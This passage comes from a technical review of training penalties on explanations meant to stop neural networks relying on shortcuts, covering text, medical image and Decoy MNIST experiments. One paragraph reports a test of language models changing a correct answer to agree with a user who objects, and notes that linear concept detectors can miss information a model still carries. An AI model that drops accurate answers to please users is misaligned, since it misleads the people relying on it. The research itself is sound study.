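Penalizing attention more than doubled attention's own score, but the ALTI score changed by only 5.5 points and the DecompX score did not change. Most of the change was in the last of the network's 12 layers, where attention's agreement with the rationales rose from 36 to 79. Agreement rose from 37 to 45 in the layer below and hardly changed further down. Training seems to have adjusted the layer that the penalty measures and left the rest of the network's computation as it was.

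The ordinary penalty on rollout had almost no effect, even on rollout itself. Ferreira and colleagues had chosen λ by classification performance, and at that strength the penalty stayed at 0.064, twice the 0.032 that a network could reach by training on the penalty alone. They therefore minimized the classification loss while constraining the penalty to stay below a bound close to its lowest possible value.

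Forcing the penalty low with rollout as the guided attribution also changed the scores for the other methods, to 87.9 for ALTI and 76.9 for DecompX, but F1 fell by more than three points. Forcing the attention penalty equally low did not reduce accuracy on the test sentences, and the DecompX score still did not change. A penalty on one layer is easy to satisfy because the network only has to change that layer.

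The network in the last row of the table was trained only on the rationales, not on the sentiment labels, yet its attributions match the rationales as well as those of any classifier in the table. High agreement on every method therefore shows that information from the rationale words dominates inside the network, but not that the network draws the right conclusion from them.

The fall in F1 also has more than one possible explanation. Ferreira and colleagues take it as a sign that relying too heavily on rationale words hurts classification. But a strict penalty on rollout constrains the attention in every layer of a pretrained network, which could hurt classification whichever words the penalty favoured. The heuristic rationales may also leave out useful words. Deleting the rationale words from each network's input, and then deleting only the other words, would measure reliance directly,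 whereas agreement between attributions and rationales measures it only as well as the attribution methods do.

### Better results on other reviews without more reliance on the rationales

The networks trained with a penalty on attention did slightly better than ordinary ones on four sets of reviews from other sources. The table gives the mean F1 and standard deviation over the 15 runs.

| Reviews | Ordinary | Penalty on attention | Penalty on rollout, forced low |
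|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 91.0 ± 4.4 | 93.1 ± 2.4 | 89.6 ± 2.7 |
| Yelp | 94.4 ± 1.0 | 95.1 ± 0.4 | 92.4 ± 0.8 |
| IMDB | 91.2 ± 1.6 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 89.2 ± 0.9 |
| Amazon films and TV | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 84.1 ± 0.6 | 81.4 ± 0.8 |

The penalized networks that improved on unfamiliar reviews showed little sign of relying more on rationale words, and those that did show signs of this got worse on all four collections. This suggests that greater reliance on rationale words does not explain the improvement.

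Part of the explanation is that a few runs without the penalty generalized very badly and pulled the average down, and training with the penalty produced fewer such runs. If 13 of 15 runs score 93 and two score 78, the average is 91. Bringing the two bad runs up to 93 raises the average to 93, but the typical run is no better. The gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. By a rough calculation from the table, only the gain on Yelp exceeds two standard errors.

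Agreement with the rationales also did not predict which runs would classify the new reviews best, whether Ferreira and colleagues measured it on the original sentences or on the new reviews.

It is less clear why a penalty on the top layer's attention should prevent bad runs. Perhaps any mild constraint there would prevent them, whatever words it favoured. No known shortcut fails on any of the four collections, so the ordinary network may have had little to correct. The study tested only one task and one model, which Ferreira and colleagues list as a limitation.

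### Random annotations as a control

If a penalty works as a general constraint, random annotations should help as much as human ones. Shrestha and colleagues had found this for several methods in visual question answering, where a model answers questions about pictures. In *VISFIS* (2022), Ying, Hase and Bansal tried to build a method that benefits more from human annotations than from random ones.

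The models receive a picture as a list of detected objects, and annotations mark the objects that matter for each question. Training adds four objectives to the ordinary loss. The model should answer correctly when given only the marked objects, be uncertain when given only the unmarked ones, assign the unmarked objects near-zero attribution, and rank objects by importance much as a person would.

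On CLEVR-XAI, a set of computer-generated scenes, the combination raised the accuracy of UpDn, a standard model for the task, from 36.8% to 43.8% on a shifted test set. With random annotations, accuracy fell to 33.3%. The pattern was the same on two sets of real photographs, so the content of the annotations mattered, not just the presence of a penalty.

But the gain did not come from making the attributions more like the human annotations. The table gives separate results for some of the objectives. Agreement is the rank correlation between the attributions and the annotations, multiplied by 100.

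| Training | Accuracy on shifted data (%) | Agreement with annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.8 | 28.8 |
| Attributions should match annotations | 41.6 | 37.2 |
| Correct answers from marked objects alone | 40.9 | 16.3 |
| Uncertainty without marked objects | 38.3 | 8.6 |
| All four objectives | 43.8 | 22.7 |

The most accurate model agreed with the annotations less than the ordinary model did. Across all models trained on this dataset, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.14, with an uncertainty of 0.19.

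Ying and colleagues then sorted four million individual predictions by how faithful their attributions were, as measured by the two deletion scores, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Among the most faithful group, the fitted chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% when the attributions contradicted the annotations to about 90% when they matched perfectly. Among the least faithful, agreement with the annotations made almost no difference. An attribution on the right object is therefore informative only if the model depends on that object, which is what a developer wanted the attribution to establish.

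They also tested whether measures of "right reasons" on ordinary test data could predict accuracy on shifted data. Three of these measures don't use attributions. They record how often the model is right when given only the marked objects, how often its answer stays the same when unmarked objects are added, and how confident it is without any marked objects. Individually, their correlations with accuracy on shifted data were 0.33, 0.16 and 0.02. The correlation for accuracy on ordinary test data was 0.86, and adding the three measures to it gave 0.85. Only adding the model's average confidence improved the prediction, to 0.91, and that did not hold for LXMERT, a second model.

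This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to certify a model by its reasons, but the kind of shift tested limits how far it generalizes. The shifted test set changes how often each type of question goes with each answer. If most "how many" questions have the answer "two" in training and "three" in the test, a model that guesses from the wording will fail, and measures of which objects it uses may not reveal the problem. Those measures might be more informative if the shift involved the unmarked objects.

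### Chest X-rays, where the shortcut has no clear boundary

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2021), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, did study shifts in the image itself. They trained ResNet-18 with several methods that use a mask of the relevant region:

- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the region in every training image. The test images are intact.
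- The activation-difference method runs the network on both the shuffled and the intact image. It adds λ‖o(x_masked) − o(x)‖ to the loss, where o is the output of a late layer, so the two versions should look the same to the classifier.
- Adversarial training has the same aim, but a second network tries to tell the two versions apart and the first learns to prevent it.
- GradMask penalizes the gradient, outside the region, of the difference between the two class scores.
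- The 2017 loss treats everything outside the region as irrelevant.

The first experiment used artificial images that contain one or two crosses. In the training images, a small box sits in the bottom left corner when there is one cross and in the bottom right when there are two. In the test images, the corners are swapped. A network that relies on the box gets every test image wrong and has an AUC of 0, as the network with ordinary training did.

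All the other methods improved on this, although GradMask and the 2017 loss trained unstably and never reached the best scores. Across runs, networks whose attributions fell on the crosses also tended to generalize. The exception was masked training, which generalized well even though its attributions still highlighted the box.

Those attributions may be accurate. A network that has never seen the box can still respond to it, because the filters that detect the edges of a cross also detect the edges of a box. Suppose the network counts crosses and counts the box as 0.3 of a cross. Images with one cross then score 1.3 and images with two score 2.3, whichever corner the box is in, and a threshold of 1.5 separates them. Removing the box would never change the answer, but it would lower the score by 0.3, so the network relies on the box in the sense used here.

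Viviano and colleagues then built two tasks from real X-rays. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart. During training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one hospital archive and 10% from another, and in the test images the proportions were reversed. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, where the archives differ visibly. In the other task, the network had to detect pneumonia. The shortcut was the direction from which the X-ray was taken, and radiologists' boxes around the affected areas served as masks.

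The table gives AUC on the reversed test images. Overlap compares the mask with an equal number of pixels highlighted by occlusion and ranges from 0 to 1. Occlusion, which none of the penalties used, blanks out one square of the image at a time and records the change in the output.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
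| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
| Activation difference | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| 2017 loss | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The activation-difference method had the best AUC on pneumonia but half the overlap of the ordinary network, with about 8% of the highlighted area inside the boxes compared with about 15%. On the heart task, masked training had the highest AUC and the lowest overlap. Viviano and colleagues found no positive correlation between AUC and overlap in either real task.

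On pneumonia, as with the film reviews, GradMask improved the guided attributions but not the unguided ones. Its overlap rose from 0.10 to 0.17 when measured with input gradients, which its penalty controls almost directly, but stayed at 0.08 when measured with occlusion. The AUC rose substantially, from 0.20 to 0.49, but that is still no better than guessing.

A mask works poorly against these shortcuts because the direction of the X-ray alters the whole image, including the lungs, so a network can recognize it from pixels inside the box. Its attributions can then fall inside the box even though it relies on the shortcut. Viviano and colleagues conclude that the cause of poor generalization may not always be confined to a particular part of the image.

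These results have several limitations. The researchers chose settings using validation images with the same reversal as the test images, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut could not do. The 2017 loss changed neither measure much on pneumonia, so its penalty may have been too weak. The researchers tried λ values only up to 10, while Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000, though such values are hard to compare between studies. The correction also lowered performance when there was nothing to correct. With both archives equally represented among sick and healthy patients, ordinary training reached an AUC of 0.93 on the heart task, compared with 0.63 for the activation-difference method.

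### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

In all these experiments, the researchers knew what the shortcut was. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examined whether explanations would reveal a shortcut to someone who did not already know about it. Its networks had no explanation penalty, but the question matters just as much for penalized ones, since a developer can only mark a shortcut that someone has noticed.

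They added one of three signals to a single class of training images: a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The networks were trained to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays or identify dog breeds. To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added the signal to images that the network had not assigned to the affected class and measured the share that switched to that class, which they called the spurious score. Networks scoring above 0.85 counted as relying on the signal, and those scoring below 0.1 on all three signals counted as normal.

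The table shows how closely attribution maps of tagged images resembled a map that marks only the tag (1 means identical).

| Attribution method | Hand: relies on tag | Hand: normal | Dogs: relies on tag | Dogs: normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

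SmoothGrad averages input gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals passing back through the network. All four methods found the tag when the network relied on it. But they also highlighted the tag in normal networks, and for dogs, the input gradient highlighted it even more strongly in normal networks than in those that relied on it. A normal network may respond a little to a tag without changing its answer, so some of this attribution could be correct. Still, a developer seeing such a map could not tell which kind of network had produced it. With the blurred background, no method was reliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

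When the images had no tag, the maps gave no clear sign that the network would react to one. Maps from the two kinds of network did differ, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation. But a difference doesn't reveal its cause, and a developer usually has no normal network for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, but argues that some methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

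Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median was 4 among people who saw only predictions and 3 among people who also saw explanations, so explanations made people more doubtful but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Telling people about possible shortcuts made a difference with only one type of explanation, which scores named concepts such as "tag" instead of pixels, and the median for that type fell to 2.

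Attribution maps therefore cannot confirm whether a penalty has worked, but the spurious score can if the feature can be pasted into an image. If adding a patch changes 90 of 100 correct cancer diagnoses to "benign" before penalized training and 8 afterwards, the model relies less on the patch, whatever the maps show.

### Concepts inside larger models

Penalties on a concept inside a network raise the same question, because developers usually check for the concept with a detector similar to the one used in training. Fel and colleagues show that this check can mislead. While training on their bird photographs, they applied LEACE at one layer to remove the average difference between land and water backgrounds. A new linear detector trained at that layer then recognized the background hardly better than chance (AUC 0.59). The layer still carried the background in a form that a linear detector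 could not read, since a nonlinear detector scored above 0.98 there and linear detectors worked again two layers later.

This is why their evidence from language models rests on behaviour. They ask an OLMo model a factual multiple-choice question, object to whatever it answers, and count how often it changes its answer. This score doesn't use the direction that the penalty acts on. After the penalty had kept the rate down in the 7-billion-parameter model, a newly trained linear detector could still detect agreement with the user perfectly, while the original detector's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931. The model apparently still represented the concept and had not learned to act on it more. A model that never changed its answer would also score well, so this measure needs a companion test in which the user is right.

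*CAT* (2025) guides attention in language models, much as the film-review experiment did, but towards words that cause the outcome. People write a few examples, and an assistant model uses them to mark the causal words in a large dataset. The paper reports better accuracy on shifted data. If the shift changes what the misleading words predict, the better accuracy is evidence that the model relies on different features. The redirected attention is much weaker evidence, because BigBird-RoBERTa easily satisfied a penalty on its attention.

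*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) presents CREDIT, a method that trains a language model to report which information its answer depended on, including information it should have ignored. The training labels come from counterfactual answers, which show whether the answer changes when a piece of information does. This avoids rewarding the model for an explanation that only looks right, but it doesn't remove any shortcut the model uses.

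### What a claim of changed reliance needs

In the clearest successes, such as Decoy MNIST, the experimenters knew the shortcut, it occupied only a few pixels, and they could change it at test time without touching anything else. The direction of an X-ray meets only the first condition. Reviews from another website may meet none of them. A success on decoy data therefore shows that a penalty can change reliance, and each new use needs its own evidence:

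1. Change the feature and record how the output moves, both for the penalized network and for an ordinary one. It helps to add the feature as well as remove it, and to record probabilities as well as classes. A neutral edit of the same size shows how much the editing itself disturbs the network.
2. Compute attributions with methods that the penalty did not use. They should cover the whole network and have different blind spots. An input-gradient map is a poor check on a penalty that acts on another form of the gradient.
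3. Train with several seeds and report the spread. With a standard deviation of 4.4 points, as for ordinary training on the Movies reviews, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 6 points, three times the average gain from the penalty.
4. Test on data where the marked feature no longer predicts the label, and choose λ on other data.
5. Repeat the training with random or misplaced annotations at the same penalty strength.

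The results are most useful in combination, because each check alone leaves another explanation open.

| Result after penalized training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Only the guided attributions change | The network relies on the same features as before |
| The output stops responding to the feature, but accuracy on shifted data stays low | The network uses a substitute or another shortcut |
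| Accuracy on shifted data improves as much with random annotations | The penalty acts as a general constraint |
| Accuracy on shifted data improves, but the output still responds to the feature | The response is too small or too uniform to change the class, or something else improved |
| The output stops responding, accuracy on shifted data improves, and random annotations achieve neither | The penalty changed reliance as intended |

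Most of these checks work only if someone has already identified the feature. The best available test for a shortcut that nobody suspects is to run the network on data from a source not used in training, such as another hospital with different machines and practices. If accuracy drops there, something is wrong, and the search for the feature can start with the cases the network gets wrong.

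## Do these penalties beat masking, perturbing or removing the unwanted feature?

A developer who has identified an unwanted feature can often change it directly instead of penalizing its attributions. The simplest change is to remove the feature from every input, in training and in use. In a table, this means dropping a column. In text, it can mean replacing each word on a list with the same token. Removal has done well in several comparisons with penalties, including those on Dembinsky and colleagues' clothing images and Viviano and colleagues' heart X-rays.

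However, removing the unwanted feature can leave a new clue. In the skin-cancer archive, only benign images have coloured patches. If a developer paints every patch black, the black ellipse still identifies an image as benign, and a network can learn that rule just as easily. Dropping the images with patches avoids the problem but discards 46% of the benign images.

Heo and colleagues proposed perturbing the feature instead. They change the marked feature during training but keep the label, so the network has to learn to give the same answer whatever value the feature takes.

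### How perturbation training works

The methods they tested all approximate one objective:

L(θ) = Σₙ [ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) + α · max ℓ(f(xₙ + mₙ · ε), yₙ)]

Here ℓ is the ordinary loss, and ε is a change to the input that the mask m confines to the marked features. The maximum covers all changes of at most κ per feature, and α sets the weight of the second term. The objective directly penalizes reliance on the marked features that raises the loss under changes of up to κ, without using attributions.

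For example, suppose a benign skin image has a patch of strength p = 1, and a classifier gives the image a benign score of 0.5 + 2p and a malignant score of 1. The loss is 0.20. If κ = 1, p can fall to 0, which raises the loss to 0.97. The second term stays high until the network relies less on the patch or uses more evidence from the lesion.

The simplest method adds random noise to the marked features and averages the loss over several samples. It can easily miss the problem. In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 gives an average loss of only about 0.23, because p rarely falls far enough to change the answer.

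A second method searches for the change to the marked features that raises the loss most. It takes seven small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss. The search can miss the worst change if it gets stuck at a local maximum.

Interval bounds cover every allowed change at once. The program starts with the lowest and highest values of each marked feature and calculates the lowest and highest possible output of every unit, layer by layer. It then computes the loss from the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest for the others. If that loss is small enough, no allowed change can make the network misclassify the example.

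These bounds are usually wider than they need to be, because the calculation treats related quantities as independent. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic places x − x between −1 and 1, even though it is always 0. The excess tends to grow with each layer. Heo and colleagues recommend interval bounds only for networks with fewer than four layers, though they also used them on networks with seven.

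### What the theory predicts

Heo and colleagues compared perturbations with gradient penalties by analysing a Gaussian process, a statistical model that infers a smooth function from data. The model has two input features, the second of which is the shortcut. Each feature has a length scale, which is how far the feature must move before the output can change much. The inverse squares of both length scales are drawn from the same Gamma distribution, with mean a/b, so a small a/b produces a smooth function.

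According to their first theorem, even if the gradient on the shortcut is zero at every training example, changing the shortcut by δ elsewhere still changes the output by at least an amount proportional to δ · a/b. Reducing this change in output requires a smaller a/b, which also flattens the response to the real feature. Smoothing the two features separately would avoid this conflict, but neural networks usually have only general smoothing controls, such as weight decay. The proof assumes that δ is small compared with the shortcut's distance from every training example. The result also omits constants, so it shows what the change in output depends on but not how large it will be.

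The second theorem concerns a function trained on perturbed inputs. It limits the deviation to:

2C · (a/b) · δₘₐₓ · fₘₐₓ

δₘₐₓ is the greatest distance between a possible value of the shortcut and the nearest training example, and fₘₐₓ is the largest output. C measures how well the perturbations cover the shortcut's range. It is the greatest distance, along the shortcut's axis, from any possible input to one where the trained model has a low loss. If the shortcut runs from 0 to 1 and the model does well only at those two values, C is 0.5. If it also does well at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, C falls to 0.125 and the limit is a quarter as large, without any extra smoothing. The theorem takes this coverage as given and doesn't show that training will achieve it.

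The evidence for neural networks is less general. For a two-layer ReLU network with zero gradients at the training examples, the limit on the remaining deviation grows with the squared size of the weights, so weight decay lowers it. In the two-dimensional experiment, the gradient penalty needed strong weight decay to straighten the boundary between classes, while interval bounds made it nearly straight without weight decay.

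### Why noise fails when many features are irrelevant

Heo and colleagues also argue against perturbations. Suppose a linear model predicts y from D irrelevant features, which all equal y exactly in the training data, and one relevant feature, which equals y plus noise with precision K (variance 1/K). If training adds independent noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, the relevant feature gets a weight of K/(K + D).

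With D = K = 10, the relevant feature's weight is 0.5. With D = 990, it is only 0.01, and the irrelevant features together get the other 0.99. The model can average the irrelevant features, and the average of 990 independent noise values has a variance of 1/990, compared with 1/10 for the relevant feature.

The result depends on adding separate noise to each feature. If training shifted all 990 features by the same random amount, averaging them would not help, and the relevant feature would get a weight of 10/11 (about 0.91). A realistic edit, such as changing the colour of a whole patch, can therefore work better than noise on each pixel.

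The gradient penalty has the same weakness in this example. In a linear model with a squared loss, independent noise of variance σ² has exactly the same average effect as a penalty on the squared input gradients with λ = σ². Raising λ to 1,000 would also bring the relevant feature's weight to 0.91, but the developer could do this without feeding the network heavily distorted inputs.

### Experiments on four datasets

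Heo and colleagues tested the methods on small networks in 2023. Their version of Decoy MNIST has the digit in one half of each image and a simple coloured decoy in the other, so it has many more irrelevant pixels than the original. The decoy reveals the label, but in the test images it matches a different digit. The plant task is to tell healthy leaves from diseased ones without using the nutrient solution behind them, and the test images have a uniform background. The skin images come from the archive with coloured patches.

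The table gives accuracy in percent on the worst group, averaged over three runs. For digits and plants, each class is a group. For skin, the groups are cancers, benign lesions with patches and benign lesions without patches.

| Training | Digits | Plants | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Contextual-decomposition penalty | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
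| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case search | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Interval bounds | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Search and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Interval bounds and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

Both stronger perturbation methods beat the gradient penalty on all three datasets, while random noise did worse than the penalty on each. Combining a perturbation method with the penalty usually worked best. Heo and colleagues say the combinations cut error by 20–90% compared with the previous best method. The better combination cut error on the worst groups by 92% for digits, 37% for plants and 17% for skin.

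Combining the two methods gives a large gain on digits because they have different faults. The gradient penalty reduced the median gradient on the decoy to 0.0023, but it also flattened the response to the digit, and the decoy's gradient was still typically 26% as large as the digit's. With interval bounds, the ratio was only 5%, but the decoy's gradient was 6.7. The combination kept both the decoy's gradient and the ratio low.

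The exact score for the gradient penalty on digits is uncertain. The paper's main table lists its worst-group accuracy as 46.2%, but a second table, which tries six values of λ, lists scores between 21.5% and 36.2%. The combinations score far higher in either case.

The plant test also somewhat favours perturbation, because the networks that used it had been trained on altered backgrounds. On skin images, the gradient penalty mostly replaced errors on benign lesions with errors on cancers. Accuracy on benign lesions without patches rose from 55.9% to 67.1%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 63.2%. Combining the penalty with worst-case search gave 69.6% on those benign lesions and 70.4% on cancers.

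In a direct test, the models still relied considerably on the patches. When the researchers painted over the patches in benign images with the patch's average colour, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 62.2% after worst-case training and from 98.5% to 81.6% after interval-bound training. Adding the gradient penalty to interval-bound training made little difference, and accuracy fell from 99.6% to 82.5%. The results varied widely between runs, and the researchers did not report this test for the gradient penalty alone.

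The fourth dataset was a six-class subset of Salient ImageNet, which marks the irrelevant regions of everyday photographs. After ordinary training, a pretrained ResNet-18 scored 96.4% on clean images and 87.5% when noise covered the irrelevant regions. The gradient penalty lowered these figures to 88.3% and 82.2%. Worst-case search gave 93.8% and 90.2%, and combining it with the penalty gave 94.6% and 93.8%. The combined network was the least affected by the noise, but scored about two points lower on clean images than the ordinarily trained one.

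On skin images, training with the gradient penalty took 2.3 times as long as ordinary training. Training with interval bounds took 2.2 times as long, and training with worst-case search took 4.9 times as long. Adding the gradient penalty to these two methods raised the figures to 3.5 and 7.0.

### Penalizing gradients throughout a neighbourhood

In 2025, Ghitu and colleagues compared these methods with their own, R4. For each training example, R4 considers the neighbourhood of inputs that differ from it only in the marked features, by at most ε, and penalizes the largest gradient on those features. If that gradient never exceeds δ, changing the marked features by ε can't change the output by more than δε, so the penalty limits the model's reliance on them throughout the neighbourhood. If a yes/no feature's effect occurs entirely at values between 0 and 1, the neighbourhood has to include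 some of those values for the penalty to detect it.

The largest gradient is hard to find, so R4 has three versions, which use random samples, a gradient search or interval bounds. The interval version builds on *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022), which calculates intervals through the backward pass as well as the forward pass. This gives a guaranteed range for each input gradient and takes about as much computation as four forward passes.

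The formulas for all three versions measure how much the gradient changes within the neighbourhood. A linear model's gradient never changes, however heavily the model uses the shortcut, so an implementation also needs to penalize the gradient's size, as the main objective does.

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The first two datasets have artificial squares in the corners, and the last two are the skin archive and the plant images.

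| Training | Digits with squares | Skin with squares | Skin archive | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 85.4 | 68.3 | 63.0 | 64.8 |
| Interval bounds on the output | 83.7 | 67.5 | 69.6 | 72.4 |
| Both | 88.1 | 70.1 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| R4, random samples | 88.9 | 69.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
| R4, gradient search | 89.5 | 70.5 | 66.7 | 79.2 |
| R4, interval bounds | 94.7 | 78.1 | 71.5 | 82.3 |

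The gradient penalty and interval bounds on the output did about equally well on the artificial squares. Interval bounds did better on the other two datasets, but on plants both methods had a standard deviation of more than 20 points. The interval version of R4 was best on three of the four datasets, though its accuracy dropped quickly when the researchers changed the number of layers.

Part of the older methods' success, which had been attributed to the masks, may come from the general smoothing effect of weight decay. When Ghitu and colleagues kept weight decay fixed and reduced the share of digit images with masks, the accuracy of those methods hardly changed, but it fell quickly when they moved weight decay away from its tuned value.

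They also tested BERT on film reviews. In training, every positive review began with "spielberg" and every negative one with "jonah", while the test reviews contained one of the two names at random. Average accuracy was 50.0% with ordinary training, 71.4% with the gradient penalty and 86.8% with the search version of R4, which tries other misleading words in place of the marked ones. The comparison did not include deleting the two names, which would have removed this shortcut completely.

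### Masking and repainting images automatically

All these methods depend on a mask. *MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to generate masks from the network itself, much like the "find another explanation" procedure. The researchers train an ordinary network, use a version of Grad-CAM to make a heat map of the important pixels in each training image, and set to zero any pixel that scores more than two standard deviations above the map's average. They then fine-tune the network on the masked images for only one epoch with a low learning rate, because longer training made it forget what it had learned.

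On CelebA, a set of portraits in which few blond people are men, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified hair colour correctly for 47.2% of the worst group. MaskTune raised this to 78.0%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. On Waterbirds, Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues first corrected mislabelled birds and removed images that contained both waterbirds and landbirds. This raised the ordinary network's worst-group accuracy from the published 60% to 80.8%, and MaskTune raised it to 86.4%. Cleaning the data seems to have helped more than masking.

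MaskTune hides whatever the original network used most, whether or not it is a shortcut, so it makes the network use more features without determining which ones are right. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues also use it for abstention, multiplying the probabilities from the original and fine-tuned networks and giving no answer when the product is too low. If one network had learned "grass" and the other "cow", the pair would often abstain on a cow at the beach.

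Another option is to replace the background with a realistic one. *MaskMedPaint* (Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi, 2024) fine-tunes the image generator Stable Diffusion on labelled medical images and on unlabelled backgrounds from where the classifier will be used. The generator keeps the region that matters and repaints the rest. The classifier, a DenseNet121, then trains on both the original and repainted images.

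Their skin experiment used rulers as the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on images like those in training and on images from the target setting, where relying on rulers no longer helps.

| Training | Like the training images | Target images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 14.6% |
| Everything outside the lesion masked out | 67.1% | 38.5% |
| Background repainted | 74.6% | 34.4% |
| Larger training set chosen using ruler labels | 62.8% | 74.2% |

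Plain masking did about as well as repainting on the target images, with overlapping confidence intervals, but neither came close to training on better data. The generator often failed to break the pattern, adding rulers to 39.3% of the benign images and removing them from only 46.9% of the malignant ones. In a transfer between two chest X-ray collections, all three methods were close to guessing, with an AUC of 0.546 for repainting, 0.459 for masking and 0.490 for ordinary training. Jin and colleagues did not test an explanation penalty.

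### When a penalty is still the better tool

If the unwanted feature is a table column or a short list of words that never carry useful information, removing it takes less work than penalizing it and is more certain to succeed. A penalty becomes more attractive when the mask is so imprecise that removal would also destroy useful evidence, because a penalized network can still use pixels that someone marked by mistake.

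This protection depends on the type of error in the mask. Ghitu and colleagues tested R4 with damaged masks. Masks that were too small had little effect, but shifted masks lowered accuracy, and oversized ones did the most harm because they discouraged the network from using relevant pixels. Missing masks mattered less, at least for the interval version on digits, which kept its accuracy until no masks were left. A developer with limited time is therefore better off drawing a few accurate masks than roughly marking the whole dataset. The study did not apply the same errors to plain masking, so it doesn't measure the advantage of a soft penalty over deletion.

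A large marked area is another reason to use a penalty, preferably together with perturbations, as the half-image decoys showed. Ghitu and colleagues also argue that, in a linear model, interval-bound training controls the k irrelevant weights less well as k grows, by a factor of √k. However, their proof bounds each weight separately, and the factor disappears once the proof accounts for worst-case changes that move all the features together. The difficulty in large networks more likely comes from loose bounds and incomplete searches.

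Sometimes a feature can't be edited realistically. Changing one laboratory value but not the related ones can produce a record of an impossible patient, and a network's output for that patient may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real ones. An input-gradient penalty needs only the original record. Some priors, such as the belief that interacting genes should have similar importance, don't identify any feature to mask or remove.
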